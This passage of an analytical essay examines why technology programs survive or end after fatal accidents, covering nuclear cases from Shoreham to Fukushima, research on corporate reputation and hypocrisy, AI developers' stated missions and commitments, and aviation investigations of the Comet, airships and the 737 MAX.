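Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak*, gave more weight to the public. They argued that utilities had ordered no plants since the accident largely because activists, citizens and the media had gained power over decisions that professionals used to make. That shift in power cannot explain why orders collapsed before the accident, but it may explain why some plants that utilities had already paid for never ran.

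The clearest example is Shoreham, on Long Island. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of every reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around Shoreham and refused to help plan for an emergency. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion and tested it at low power, but agreed in 1989 to close it without selling any of its power commercially. Falling demand doesn't fully explain the decision, because the utility had already spent the money and a finished reactor is fairly cheap to run.

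Distrust stopped Shoreham because the planning rule adopted after the accident gave local governments something close to a veto. The accident had thus increased the public's power as well as its fear. Elsewhere, residents who were just as worried could only protest.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima in other countries

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded during a test at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities eventually moved hundreds of thousands of people. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. It restarted two of the station's three surviving reactors that year, and the last one ran until 2000. These reactors had an ordinary civilian purpose, but their operator was dishonest and the reactor next to them had just had the worst accident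 in the history of nuclear power. They kept running because the state needed the electricity and the people nearby had no way to stop it.

Western Europeans could object more effectively, and opposition rose across the region, especially where more fallout had landed. It later fell back towards its long-term trend, according to *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, a review by Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018). Government policies varied more than opinion did. Italy closed its plants, while France kept building them, even though its officials had misleadingly played down the fallout there. There was distrust in France, but the anti-nuclear movement had no strong political party behind it, and the country had little coal or gas of its own.

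On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Radiation killed nobody in the short term, though some elderly patients died because of the evacuation. Tepco, the plant's owner, avoided the word "meltdown" for two months. An inquiry ordered by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made because Tepco and the regulators had failed to prepare for a foreseeable tsunami.

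| Country | Nuclear share of electricity in 2010 | Response to Fukushima | Outcome, from 1 (no change) to 5 (halt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Over 20% | Closed the oldest plants at once and the last in 2023 | 5 |
| France | About 75% | Tightened safety rules and planned a smaller share, later dropping the plan | 3 |
| Britain | About 16% | Reviewed safety and kept its plans for new plants | 1 |
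| Japan | Over 25% | Shut every reactor, then restarted some under a new regulator | 3, with a long pause |

Germany's response to the Fukushima accident was less sudden than it seems, because an earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had extended the plants' lives only a few months before the accident. Afterward, Merkel argued that even a country as technologically advanced as Japan could not fully control the risk. Germans could dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet failure, but an accident in Japan suggested that one could happen in Germany too.

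In Britain, by contrast, support for nuclear power showed no sign of collapsing after the Fukushima accident. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared national surveys from before and after the accident. About a third of British people viewed nuclear power favorably throughout. The share who wanted more nuclear plants rose from 17% in early 2010 to 23% in August 2011, though part of this rise may reflect a change in method, since only the last survey was online. Poortinga (2014) concluded that any effect in Britain had disappeared within months.

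This surprised researchers. UKERC, a British energy research center, cited earlier warnings that a major accident anywhere would dramatically change the country's reluctant acceptance of nuclear power. Britain's distance from any tsunami zone may have helped. Trust may also have helped, since 41% of people in 2010 were confident that the government regulated nuclear power adequately.

In Japan, where earlier accidents and scandals had eroded most of the public's trust, only 19% thought the rules were sufficient before the accident, and 9% did afterwards. The survey questions differed, and the accident happened in Japan, so comparing the two countries is not a fair test of how trust affects the outcome. But the Japanese figures fit the idea that low trust leaves a program vulnerable.

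Bauer and colleagues compared opinion on nuclear power in 23 countries, excluding Japan, between 1996 and 2016. Distance from Fukushima and similar physical factors explained little of the variation. Dependence on nuclear power explained some, and the model worked better when it also included each country's reaction to Chernobyl and its long-term acceptance of nuclear power. They interpret this as cultural memory, in which people understand a new accident through the previous one. Lasting differences in politics or energy supply could produce the same pattern. The study also found that people asked after an accident how much their views have changed tend to exaggerate the change, so surveys of the same people before and after are more reliable.

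In one of two such Swiss studies, *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) surveyed 463 people in the autumn before the accident, immediately after it and again in October 2011. Acceptance fell moderately on average, but people who had been more favorable than others mostly remained so. Respondents' earlier attitudes also strongly influenced which future energy mix they preferred.

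Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, found that a change in how people saw the benefits of nuclear power explained who stopped supporting it. Their 561 respondents also saw slightly more risk than before, but this did not explain who turned against it. They were interviewed for the second time about 20 months after the accident, when the Swiss government had already decided to phase out its reactors, so people may have concluded that the country could manage without them. This is the best evidence here that purpose matters, and it suggests that an accident can weaken a purpose by starting a serious discussion of alternatives.

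### Reactors that came back

Japan's halt turned out to be a long pause. In 2012 the restart of two reactors drew unusually large demonstrations. The government announced a plan that year to phase out nuclear power before 2040, but qualified it within days. Replacing the lost power with imported fuel was expensive and raised carbon emissions. A new regulator imposed stricter rules, and by the end of 2025 power companies had restarted 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident. In November 2025, after more than 14 years, Tepco won the Niigata governor's approval for a restart at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

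At Three Mile Island, the undamaged reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced plans to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centers. Constellation later set a target of 2027. Pew Research Center notes similar interest in a closed plant in Iowa. People still associate Three Mile Island with nuclear danger, but renewed demand for power has revived the site, which supports the view that a lack of demand was much of the problem in 1979.

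Public support for nuclear energy has also grown. In March 2026, Gallup found that Americans' support for putting more emphasis on it was the highest it had recorded. Adults under 35 were almost evenly divided on having a plant built in their area, while those 55 and older opposed it by 59% to 39%. Memories of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident may partly explain the older group's opposition, but the age groups differ in many other ways.

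### The same technology in military hands

The US armed forces also had fatal accidents with nuclear technology, and their programs continued. On January 3, 1961, three servicemen died at SL-1, a small experimental reactor in Idaho that the Army had designed to supply heat and power to remote Arctic bases. During maintenance, one of them pulled the central control rod much too far out by hand. The power surged, and the water in the reactor exploded into steam. Investigators never learned why he did it, but they recognized that pulling out a single rod should not be enough to start a reactor. The Army abandoned the design but kept building and running other small reactors until the 1970s, when it gave them up mainly because of their cost.

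On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people aboard, including 17 civilians. A naval inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the flooding had led the reactor to shut down. Ice then seems to have blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

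The Navy responded that year with SUBSAFE, a program that requires records proving the quality of every part that keeps the sea out. The Navy had lost 16 submarines in non-combat accidents between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The nuclear fleet returned under tighter rules, which is step three on the scale of outcomes, and kept growing.

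National defense was a powerful purpose during the Cold War, but it may not fully explain why the Navy's nuclear program survived its accidents, which also differed from Three Mile Island in other ways. The dead had accepted military or technical duty, and submariners were volunteers. No family living nearby had to leave home. The *Thresher*'s reactor also did not cause the sinking, so the loss was better evidence about pipes and welding than about nuclear power.

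Secrecy is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because it did not hide the harm. The sinking of the *Thresher* was front-page news within a day, and newspapers also reported the deaths at SL-1. The Navy did keep most of the *Thresher* inquiry classified until a court ordered its release in 2020, which spared it years of argument about its mistakes and may have prevented a scandal.

Command authority probably mattered more. The Navy owned the submarines, employed the crews, and did not need a county's help or an investor's money to send the submarines back to sea. Such authority can keep a program going even when its only purpose is to make electricity, as it did with the surviving reactors at Chernobyl.

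The date may matter as much as any of these. In 1966 part of the core melted at Fermi 1, a civilian reactor near Detroit. Nobody was hurt, there was little public reaction, and the reactor ran again in 1970. Americans in the 1960s tolerated this civilian accident about as calmly as the military ones, which suggests that general trust in authorities explains much of the tolerance that one might attribute to a military purpose. The US Navy has had no comparable reactor accident since that trust fell, so there is no American case that shows how the public would react to a military accident without it.

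People have since cited the Navy's record as an argument for civilian reactors. In 1999 a 73-year-old cashier in Ohio explained why he still supported nuclear power: "We have nuclear submarines and other nuclear devices that seem to work OK" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*).

Distrust was high in a later military case, the sinking of the Russian nuclear submarine *Kursk* in August 2000 with 118 men aboard. Officials gave false accounts of the accident and at first declined foreign help. With television cameras present, relatives of the crew accused them of lying. Russia still kept its nuclear submarines and built more. The submarines' military purpose may explain this, but the families also had no way to force a halt through a referendum or a county government that could refuse to cooperate.

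## When claiming a good purpose makes an accident worse

In the cases so far, a good purpose has protected a program or made little difference, but it could also make the public less forgiving. A company that says it exists to benefit humanity invites people to judge it by that standard, so an accident may look like a broken promise. Business researchers have studied whether a good purpose protects a company or hurts it, mostly in companies that recalled products, faced lawsuits or gave to charity.

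### Good works as insurance

In *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, Godfrey (2005) argued that "good deeds earn chits". A company that gives to charity gains moral capital, or a reputation for good character. If it later harms someone, people ask whether it was reckless or just unlucky, much as a court considers a defendant's state of mind. They are more likely to decide that a company with moral capital was unlucky, and so to punish it less. In BYU Marriott's *Corporate philanthropy adds to shareholder wealth, says BYU study*, Godfrey said managers should see giving as "reputation insurance", which may shorten boycotts and reduce fines.

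Godfrey counted a gift as philanthropy only if the company got nothing explicit in exchange, so paying for a sports arena that carries the company's name is marketing. People also disagree about what is good, so a gift that impresses one community may offend another.

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The relationship between corporate social responsibility and shareholder value*, tested the idea on 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price after bad news with the price expected without it. Activities meant to help society at large gave the share price some protection, but those aimed at the company's trading partners gave none, perhaps because people see them as ordinary business.

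This is reasonable evidence that the insurance exists, but it comes from investors, who were guessing how customers, courts and regulators would react. Most lawsuits are also much less shocking than a fatal accident.

### A good reputation as a liability

Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild found the opposite in *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), a study of American car recalls from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with better reputations lost more market share after a recall. Buyers had expected more of them, so a defect was a bigger disappointment.

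Both findings can be true, because a trusted company has more trust to lose. Suppose again that a careful operator has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. The table shows how much one accident should reduce people's belief that an operator is careful.

| Belief that the operator is careful, before the accident | After it | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 43 points |
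| 50% | 9% | 41 points |
| 20% | 2% | 18 points |

The most trusted operator loses the most trust and still ends up with more than any other. Whether researchers call its reputation a liability or an asset therefore depends on whether they measure the trust it lost or the trust that remains. Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, also found that a product's reputation can have a different effect from that of the firm that makes it.

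Hypocrisy is more damaging than disappointment because it changes what people think of a company's earlier good deeds. Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz defined corporate hypocrisy in 2009 as the belief that a firm "claims to be something that it is not". In their experiments, people read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. They judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. A mission statement nearly always comes before an accident, but companies could reduce the damage by warning people that they might fall short.

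### Worse than doing no good at all

A company may lose credit for the good it does even when nothing has gone wrong. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. When the public learned that it was for-profit and that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, the criticism was so fierce that the company soon collapsed. By his account, donations from one annual fundraiser fell from $71 million to $11 million.

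Newman and Cain reproduced this reaction in experiments in *Tainted Altruism* (2014). In one, people read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace only to win her affection. They rated him as less moral when he volunteered at a homeless shelter (4.75 out of 9) than when he volunteered at a coffee shop (5.62). In another, people chose between two fundraisers, one of whom raised more but took a share of the proceeds. Those who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 on average to avoid hiring him, while those who imagined running a corporation gave up $59,000.

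A simple reminder can reverse the effect. Newman and Cain described one businessman who gave millions to charity to attract customers and another who spent the money on advertising. People rated the donor slightly lower (5.70 against 6.34). Other participants, who were reminded that each man could have done the opposite, rated the donor higher (6.53 against 5.49). The clothing company Gap had pledged half its profits from certain products to fighting disease. According to Science 2.0's *If you donate money to Greenpeace and get a tax deduction*, people rated Gap poorly when reminded that it kept the other half, but more highly when also reminded that it didn't have to give anything.

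One explanation, from *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026), is that people reserve praise and trust for those who give something up to do good, and treat anyone who claims the reward without the sacrifice as a cheat. If so, honesty about one's motives should help. Hafenbrädl repeated the story of the lovesick volunteer with 798 participants and found a similar gap, with ratings of 4.63 for the man at the shelter and 5.33 for the man at the coffee shop. When the man told the woman at the outset why he was there, the gap nearly disappeared, with ratings of 5.07 and 5.09. About a third of that change came from a lower rating for the coffee-shop volunteer, and the rest from a higher rating for the shelter volunteer.

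In another of Hafenbrädl's experiments, a resort owner who cared only about money cleaned up a polluted beach because tourists wanted it clean. People rated him 6.53 if he advertised the cleanup and 6.98 if he kept quiet about it. They gave 7.15 to an owner who had renovated his kitchen instead. Participants were told outright that the motive was selfish, but the public has to guess at a real company's motives. A company may avoid the penalty altogether if people believe its purpose is good.

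### Suspicion of profit

The public usually guesses unkindly about companies' motives. Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017), in *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, found that people easily see how profit can give a company a reason to harm others, but overlook how it can also give a company a reason to help them. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, the more profitable people thought a large company or a whole industry was, the more harmful they judged it to be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this a mistake, since profitable companies in competitive markets tend to be the useful ones. That argument is weaker for dangerous technologies, because competition rewards a company for pleasing its customers but not for protecting bystanders.

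Barcellos and Emett (2025), in *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, measured this suspicion in a survey of 1,225 Americans. On average, respondents estimated that 47% of public companies had published unreliable accounts in the previous year, whereas about 6% correct their accounts each year. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the question also covered companies that should have made a correction and didn't, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

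Barcellos and Emett also found that people were less cynical about companies that claimed a higher purpose. About 300 people read quotations in which real, unnamed companies either described profit as their only responsibility or claimed wider ones. The difference in wording accounted for about a third of the variation in how cynical people were about the companies. In a second experiment, the effect was smaller but held even among people who leaned conservative. Nothing in either experiment contradicted the companies' claims. A company therefore has a good reason to announce a noble purpose, and doing so may hurt it only later, when something goes wrong.

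### When each prediction wins

A good record seems to protect a company best when the good deeds were costly, voluntary and unrelated to the failure. A brake failure contradicts a carmaker's reputation for well-made cars, but not the good character suggested by its gifts to hospitals. This would explain why charitable activities helped companies in court while a reputation for quality hurt carmakers in a recall, but it is only an inference, since one study measured share prices and the other measured market share. Concealment probably matters more than either kind of reputation, as it did to Jesse Gelsinger's father.

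The leading AI developers have made safety part of the reason they exist, whereas many companies promise it separately from being useful. A fatal accident at one of these developers would therefore contradict its mission. If an accident does most damage when it contradicts what a company is known for, these developers have chosen a risky purpose.

### What AI companies say they are for

| Company and date | Stated purpose | Legal structure |
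|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Nonprofit |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | Nonprofit, with a capped-profit arm from 2019 |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | The same | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation, with no cap on profit |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI systems | Public benefit corporation |
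| Anthropic, more recently | Ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI" | The same, with a trust that can elect most of the board |

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects.

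The most important change in OpenAI's wording was dropping the phrase about financial return, a promise about motive that the company could not keep once it had investors. Critics have paid more attention to the removal of "safely". In its 2023 tax return, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity", but it left out "safely" in the 2024 return. This is weaker evidence that the company's aims changed than it seems, because the mission sentence in the 2018 charter didn't contain the word either.

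The charter also made an unusual promise. OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shared its values and took safety seriously, if that project came close to building such a system first. People remember this kind of promise after an accident if the company was racing its rivals at the time.

### Cures and a race with China

Company leaders also promise cures. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

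The public values this purpose but ranks safety higher. In March 2026, Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reported how 2,012 American adults ranked priorities for AI. The top three were preventing harm and deception, keeping humans in charge, and protecting personal data. Innovation in fields such as health, education and engineering ranked below these but above concerns about jobs and the environment. The survey sample was not random, so the order of the priorities is more reliable than their exact weights. Just Capital also examined what 110 large companies had published about AI and found that only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation.

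An accident would contradict a promise of safety more directly than a promise of cures. But the promise of cures covers only some of what AI companies do. With the polio vaccine, the same product hurt people and prevented polio. If an AI agent causes deaths while doing office work, its developer can't easily defend it by pointing to a cancer drug that a different system might one day discover.

The US government also justifies AI development as a matter of international competition. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the country must win a race for global dominance in AI "just like we won the space race". President Donald Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers into a platform for AI research. It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan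 Project", the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

People who promise to win a race run little risk of looking hypocritical after an accident, because they haven't promised to be careful. Having a rival also gives officials a reason to continue, as competition with the Soviet Union did for American officials after the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. But Apollo's risks fell mainly on volunteers. People harmed by an AI system may never have chosen to take part in a race, and they could reasonably blame the government for encouraging speed.

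### Sincere commitments or commercial incentives

The companies argue that making money is part of their mission. They say frontier AI requires far more money than donors are likely to give, and that a developer without frontier models would have little influence over how others build them. Anthropic argues in its published constitution for its models that if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier".

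Some of the commitments also have legal force. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's board. Before the 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions, including a requirement that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee can stop a model's release.

According to The Washington Times (2026), the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If Hafenbrädl is right that people reward good deeds that involve sacrifice, this refusal should earn Anthropic more trust than any mission statement, because the company lost business over it.

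Critics reply that companies tend to abandon these commitments when keeping them would hurt their business. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and removed the cap six years later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy that no longer required it to stop while competitors continued. The company argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It may be right, but the same argument could be made against almost any safety measure that puts a company at a disadvantage.

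A company's commitment to a public benefit is also hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit. A bystander injured by an AI system can sue over the injury, but not over the company's failure to pursue that benefit.

Most of the evidence fits both accounts. A company that needs billions of dollars for its mission will raise money, recruit customers and release products quickly, and so will one that has stopped caring about its mission. Outsiders can tell the two apart only by decisions in which money and the mission conflict. A few such decisions support each account, and outsiders probably don't hear about most of them.

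### Musk's lawsuit

One attempt to settle the matter in court failed. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business that enriched its executives. Musk's own motives were also in dispute because he had already founded a competing AI company, xAI.

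On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), and the time limit for a claim of breach of charitable trust was three years. The jury's role was only advisory, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) noted, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

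Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted by Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, and said he would appeal. He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. OpenAI escaped liability, but the accusation that it broke its promise was neither proved nor disproved, so its critics can raise it again after an accident.

How much the dispute has hurt OpenAI's reputation so far is hard to tell. In the 2026 Axios Harris reputation ranking of 100 highly visible American companies, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. The Washington Times attributed the decline in opinion of OpenAI partly to the company's turn towards profit, but cited no poll question that tested this. Anthropic has always sought a profit too, so if the turn did hurt OpenAI, the likely reason is that OpenAI had promised something different, as research on hypocrisy would predict.

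Altman and Amodei signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, which should soften the charge of hypocrisy against both companies. In experiments by Wagner and colleagues, companies that gave this general kind of warning seemed less hypocritical when they later failed. But those companies had warned that they might not meet their own standards, not that their product might kill people who never used it. To a victim's family, the 2023 statement would show that the AI companies knew of the danger and went ahead.

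## What an investigation can save, from airships to the 737 MAX

After an accident, a program's sponsors can't change what they promised, but they can still influence how well the accident is investigated. A good investigation may save the program by showing what went wrong and that engineers can fix it. Aviation is a good test of this because investigators have examined its accidents closely for about a century, and some programs ended anyway.

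### Six parts of a good investigation

A good inquiry should be independent, well informed, fast and public. It should also reproduce the failure under controlled conditions, which gives stronger evidence of the cause than naming the most likely explanation. Someone should also test that the repair works before the program resumes.

Some of these requirements conflict. The manufacturer's engineers usually understand a machine best, so leaving them out makes an inquiry more independent but less well informed. A faster inquiry can also miss evidence, especially when it has to be recovered from the sea floor.

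### The Comet's first return

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers, flying for the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC). It gave Britain a lead over the American manufacturers that dominated the market. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual.

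On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC suspended its Comet flights the next day. Engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which assessed British airliners for certification, looked for anything that might have gone wrong. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), they thought fire was the most likely cause and made a large number of modifications. They didn't suspect the basic structure of the cabin. De Havilland had pressurized a test section about 18,000 times before it failed, and it expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights in its life.

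In March the government's Air Safety Board advised the minister to let the Comets fly again. The board admitted that nobody had found a cause, but it was satisfied that the engineers had done "everything humanly possible". Flights resumed on March 23. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and within days the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

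Many repairs had been made during the ten-week pause, but the cause was still unknown, so nobody could check whether any of them addressed it. The fleet's record alone was a reason for caution. A Comet had also broken up in a storm near Calcutta in 1953, killing 43 people, so even before Naples the fleet had lost two aircraft in flight in less than 25,000 flying hours. An Indian court had blamed the storm, and the British court later saw no good reason to disagree.

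### The water tank

After Naples the government gave the investigation to Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state research center at Farnborough. Hall decided to test a complete cabin. His engineers put a used Comet in a tank and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight and released it, while bending the wings to imitate gusts. Water hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would split rather than explode. With air, the cabin would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

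This Comet had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin split at the corner of a window after another 1,830 simulated ones. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads open a crack that slowly grows until the metal breaks. Algae in the water had discolored part of the crack, which showed that the crack had been there for several cycles before it spread.

The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900, compared with 3,060 for the one in the tank. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer doubted that both would fail so early if a typical life was 3,000 flights. The Farnborough engineers answered that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can vary by a factor of nine or more, while these three varied by a factor of 3.4. A single test also couldn't show whether the tank aircraft was typical or unusually strong.

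The court concluded from the wreckage of the Elba crash that the cabin had burst before the wing broke. An Italian fishing boat had recovered a piece of cabin roof with signs of fatigue beside a window that covered a radio aerial. Paint marks on the wing showed that pieces of the cabin had struck it while it was still whole.

The investigators could also explain why de Havilland's own fatigue test had been so reassuring. The company had first pumped the test section up to twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, this permanently stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet in service. In 1956 Britain began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

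The investigation was weaker on independence. Hall was a member of the Air Safety Board, which had recommended the return to service in March. De Havilland helped with the tests, and manufacturers, airlines and insurers each had four of the 18 seats on the Air Registration Board. Public hearings partly made up for this. A lawyer for the pilots' association asked Farnborough's head of structures for the maximum safe life of a Comet fuselage. "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all," he replied, according to The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954).

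The court cleared de Havilland of blame because the company had followed what engineers then considered good practice. The minister accepted all of the court's recommendations. Hansard (1955) records that the opposition politician Richard Stokes told Parliament such a thorough investigation would greatly reassure air travelers. Nobody seems to have tested this with a poll, but BOAC was already considering a larger order for new Comets.

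A redesigned version, the Comet 4, crossed the Atlantic on October 4, 1958. Pan American's first Boeing 707 service to Paris left New York 22 days later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *60 Years Ago This Month* (2018). The 707 carried 111 passengers on that flight, more than any scheduled flight before it, and soon took much of the market. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all versions, while Douglas sold 556 of its DC-8, another American jet. The investigation had made the Comet safe to fly again, but de Havilland did not regain its lead. The four-year gap helped the Americans, but their aircraft were also larger and cheaper to run per seat, so the Comet might have lost anyway.

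### Two airships that never returned

In the 1920s the British government planned a fleet of airships to carry passengers and mail across the empire. One of them, R101, left for India on October 4, 1930, with the air minister, Lord Thomson, aboard. It crashed in northern France early the next morning and burned, killing 48 of the 54 people on board.

A public inquiry led by Sir John Simon, a former attorney general, reported within six months. It concluded that R101 had probably lost gas from its front section in bad weather, and that it would not have left that evening if political considerations had not made the departure so desirable. The inquiry was serious and criticized the government, but the airship program did not survive. A sister ship, R100, had flown to Canada and back that summer. The government kept it in its shed for a year while deciding what to do, then sold it for scrap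 during the financial crisis of 1931.

The *Hindenburg* was a passenger airship that also served as an advertisement for Nazi Germany, with swastikas on its tail. On May 6, 1937, it caught fire while landing in New Jersey, killing 35 of the 97 people aboard and one man on the ground. American and German investigators both concluded that hydrogen had leaked and static electricity had probably ignited it, but they could not establish what had caused the leak.

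They could recommend a remedy without knowing this, since helium doesn't burn. But the United States controlled nearly all of the world's supply. Congress allowed exports for civilian use after the fire, but Interior Secretary Harold Ickes refused to approve a sale to Germany once it had annexed Austria in 1938. Germany flew one more large hydrogen airship, the *Graf Zeppelin II*, but it never carried paying passengers, and Germany scrapped it in 1940.

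Money and politics therefore explain much of what happened. Britain cut its airship program when it was short of money and had lost the minister who championed airships. The United States distrusted the Nazis and would not sell Germany helium, and the Second World War would have interrupted passenger flights anyway. Each country also had very few airships, so one crash destroyed much of its fleet, whereas an airline that lost an airplane had others.

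The rise of the airplane best explains why nobody revived the large passenger airship. Imperial Airways had opened a route from London to Karachi in 1929, which took about a week and included a train journey. In 1937 no airplane yet carried passengers across the North Atlantic, but two years later Pan American began doing so in little more than a day, compared with two or three days for the *Hindenburg*. Helium wouldn't have made airships safe in storms. The US Navy's *Akron* was filled with helium, and 73 men died when it crashed in a storm in 1933. Airplanes also crashed often in those years, but they were improving quickly and did the same job faster.

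This is the strongest historical evidence that a good alternative can outweigh both a grand purpose and a serious inquiry. It would be stronger if the inquiries had produced a testable repair, as the Comet inquiry did. But a government has less reason to pay for repairs when a better technology is on its way, so the alternative may also be why there were no such repairs.

### Two 737 MAX crashes

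The Boeing 737 MAX had a more ordinary purpose. Airbus had announced a new version of its A320, and Boeing wanted a competitor quickly. Barkett and colleagues explain that Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, partly so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor.

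On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so pilots learned of it only after the crash. The FAA did not ground the fleet. The fault could look like one airline's maintenance problem, and another crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same malfunction the day before. Boeing and the FAA believed that pilots could handle the malfunction with an existing procedure, so the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the manual while Boeing worked on new software.

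In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every three years, if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency was betting that Boeing would finish the fix before the next crash. Unlike the Comets, which had returned to service before anyone knew why they had crashed, the MAX kept flying unrepaired when the FAA already had a good idea of the cause.

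On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people. After this second crash, it was much harder to blame one airline or one crew. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on March 13, after satellite data showed that the plane had followed a path similar to that of Lion Air Flight 610.

Countries normally rely on the regulator that first certified an aircraft, so their refusal to wait for the FAA was a sign that they no longer fully trusted it. Their doubts grew as investigators examined how the FAA had approved the MAX. The agency had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that found FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers' concerns.

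Delegation had been tried before, and there were plausible reasons for it. The Comet court had defended a British system in which manufacturers employed the inspectors and the Air Registration Board supervised them. It argued that a second set of inspectors would add expense and that a manufacturer should feel responsible for its own product. Such a system works only if the regulator has enough expertise and independence to notice when the manufacturer is wrong.

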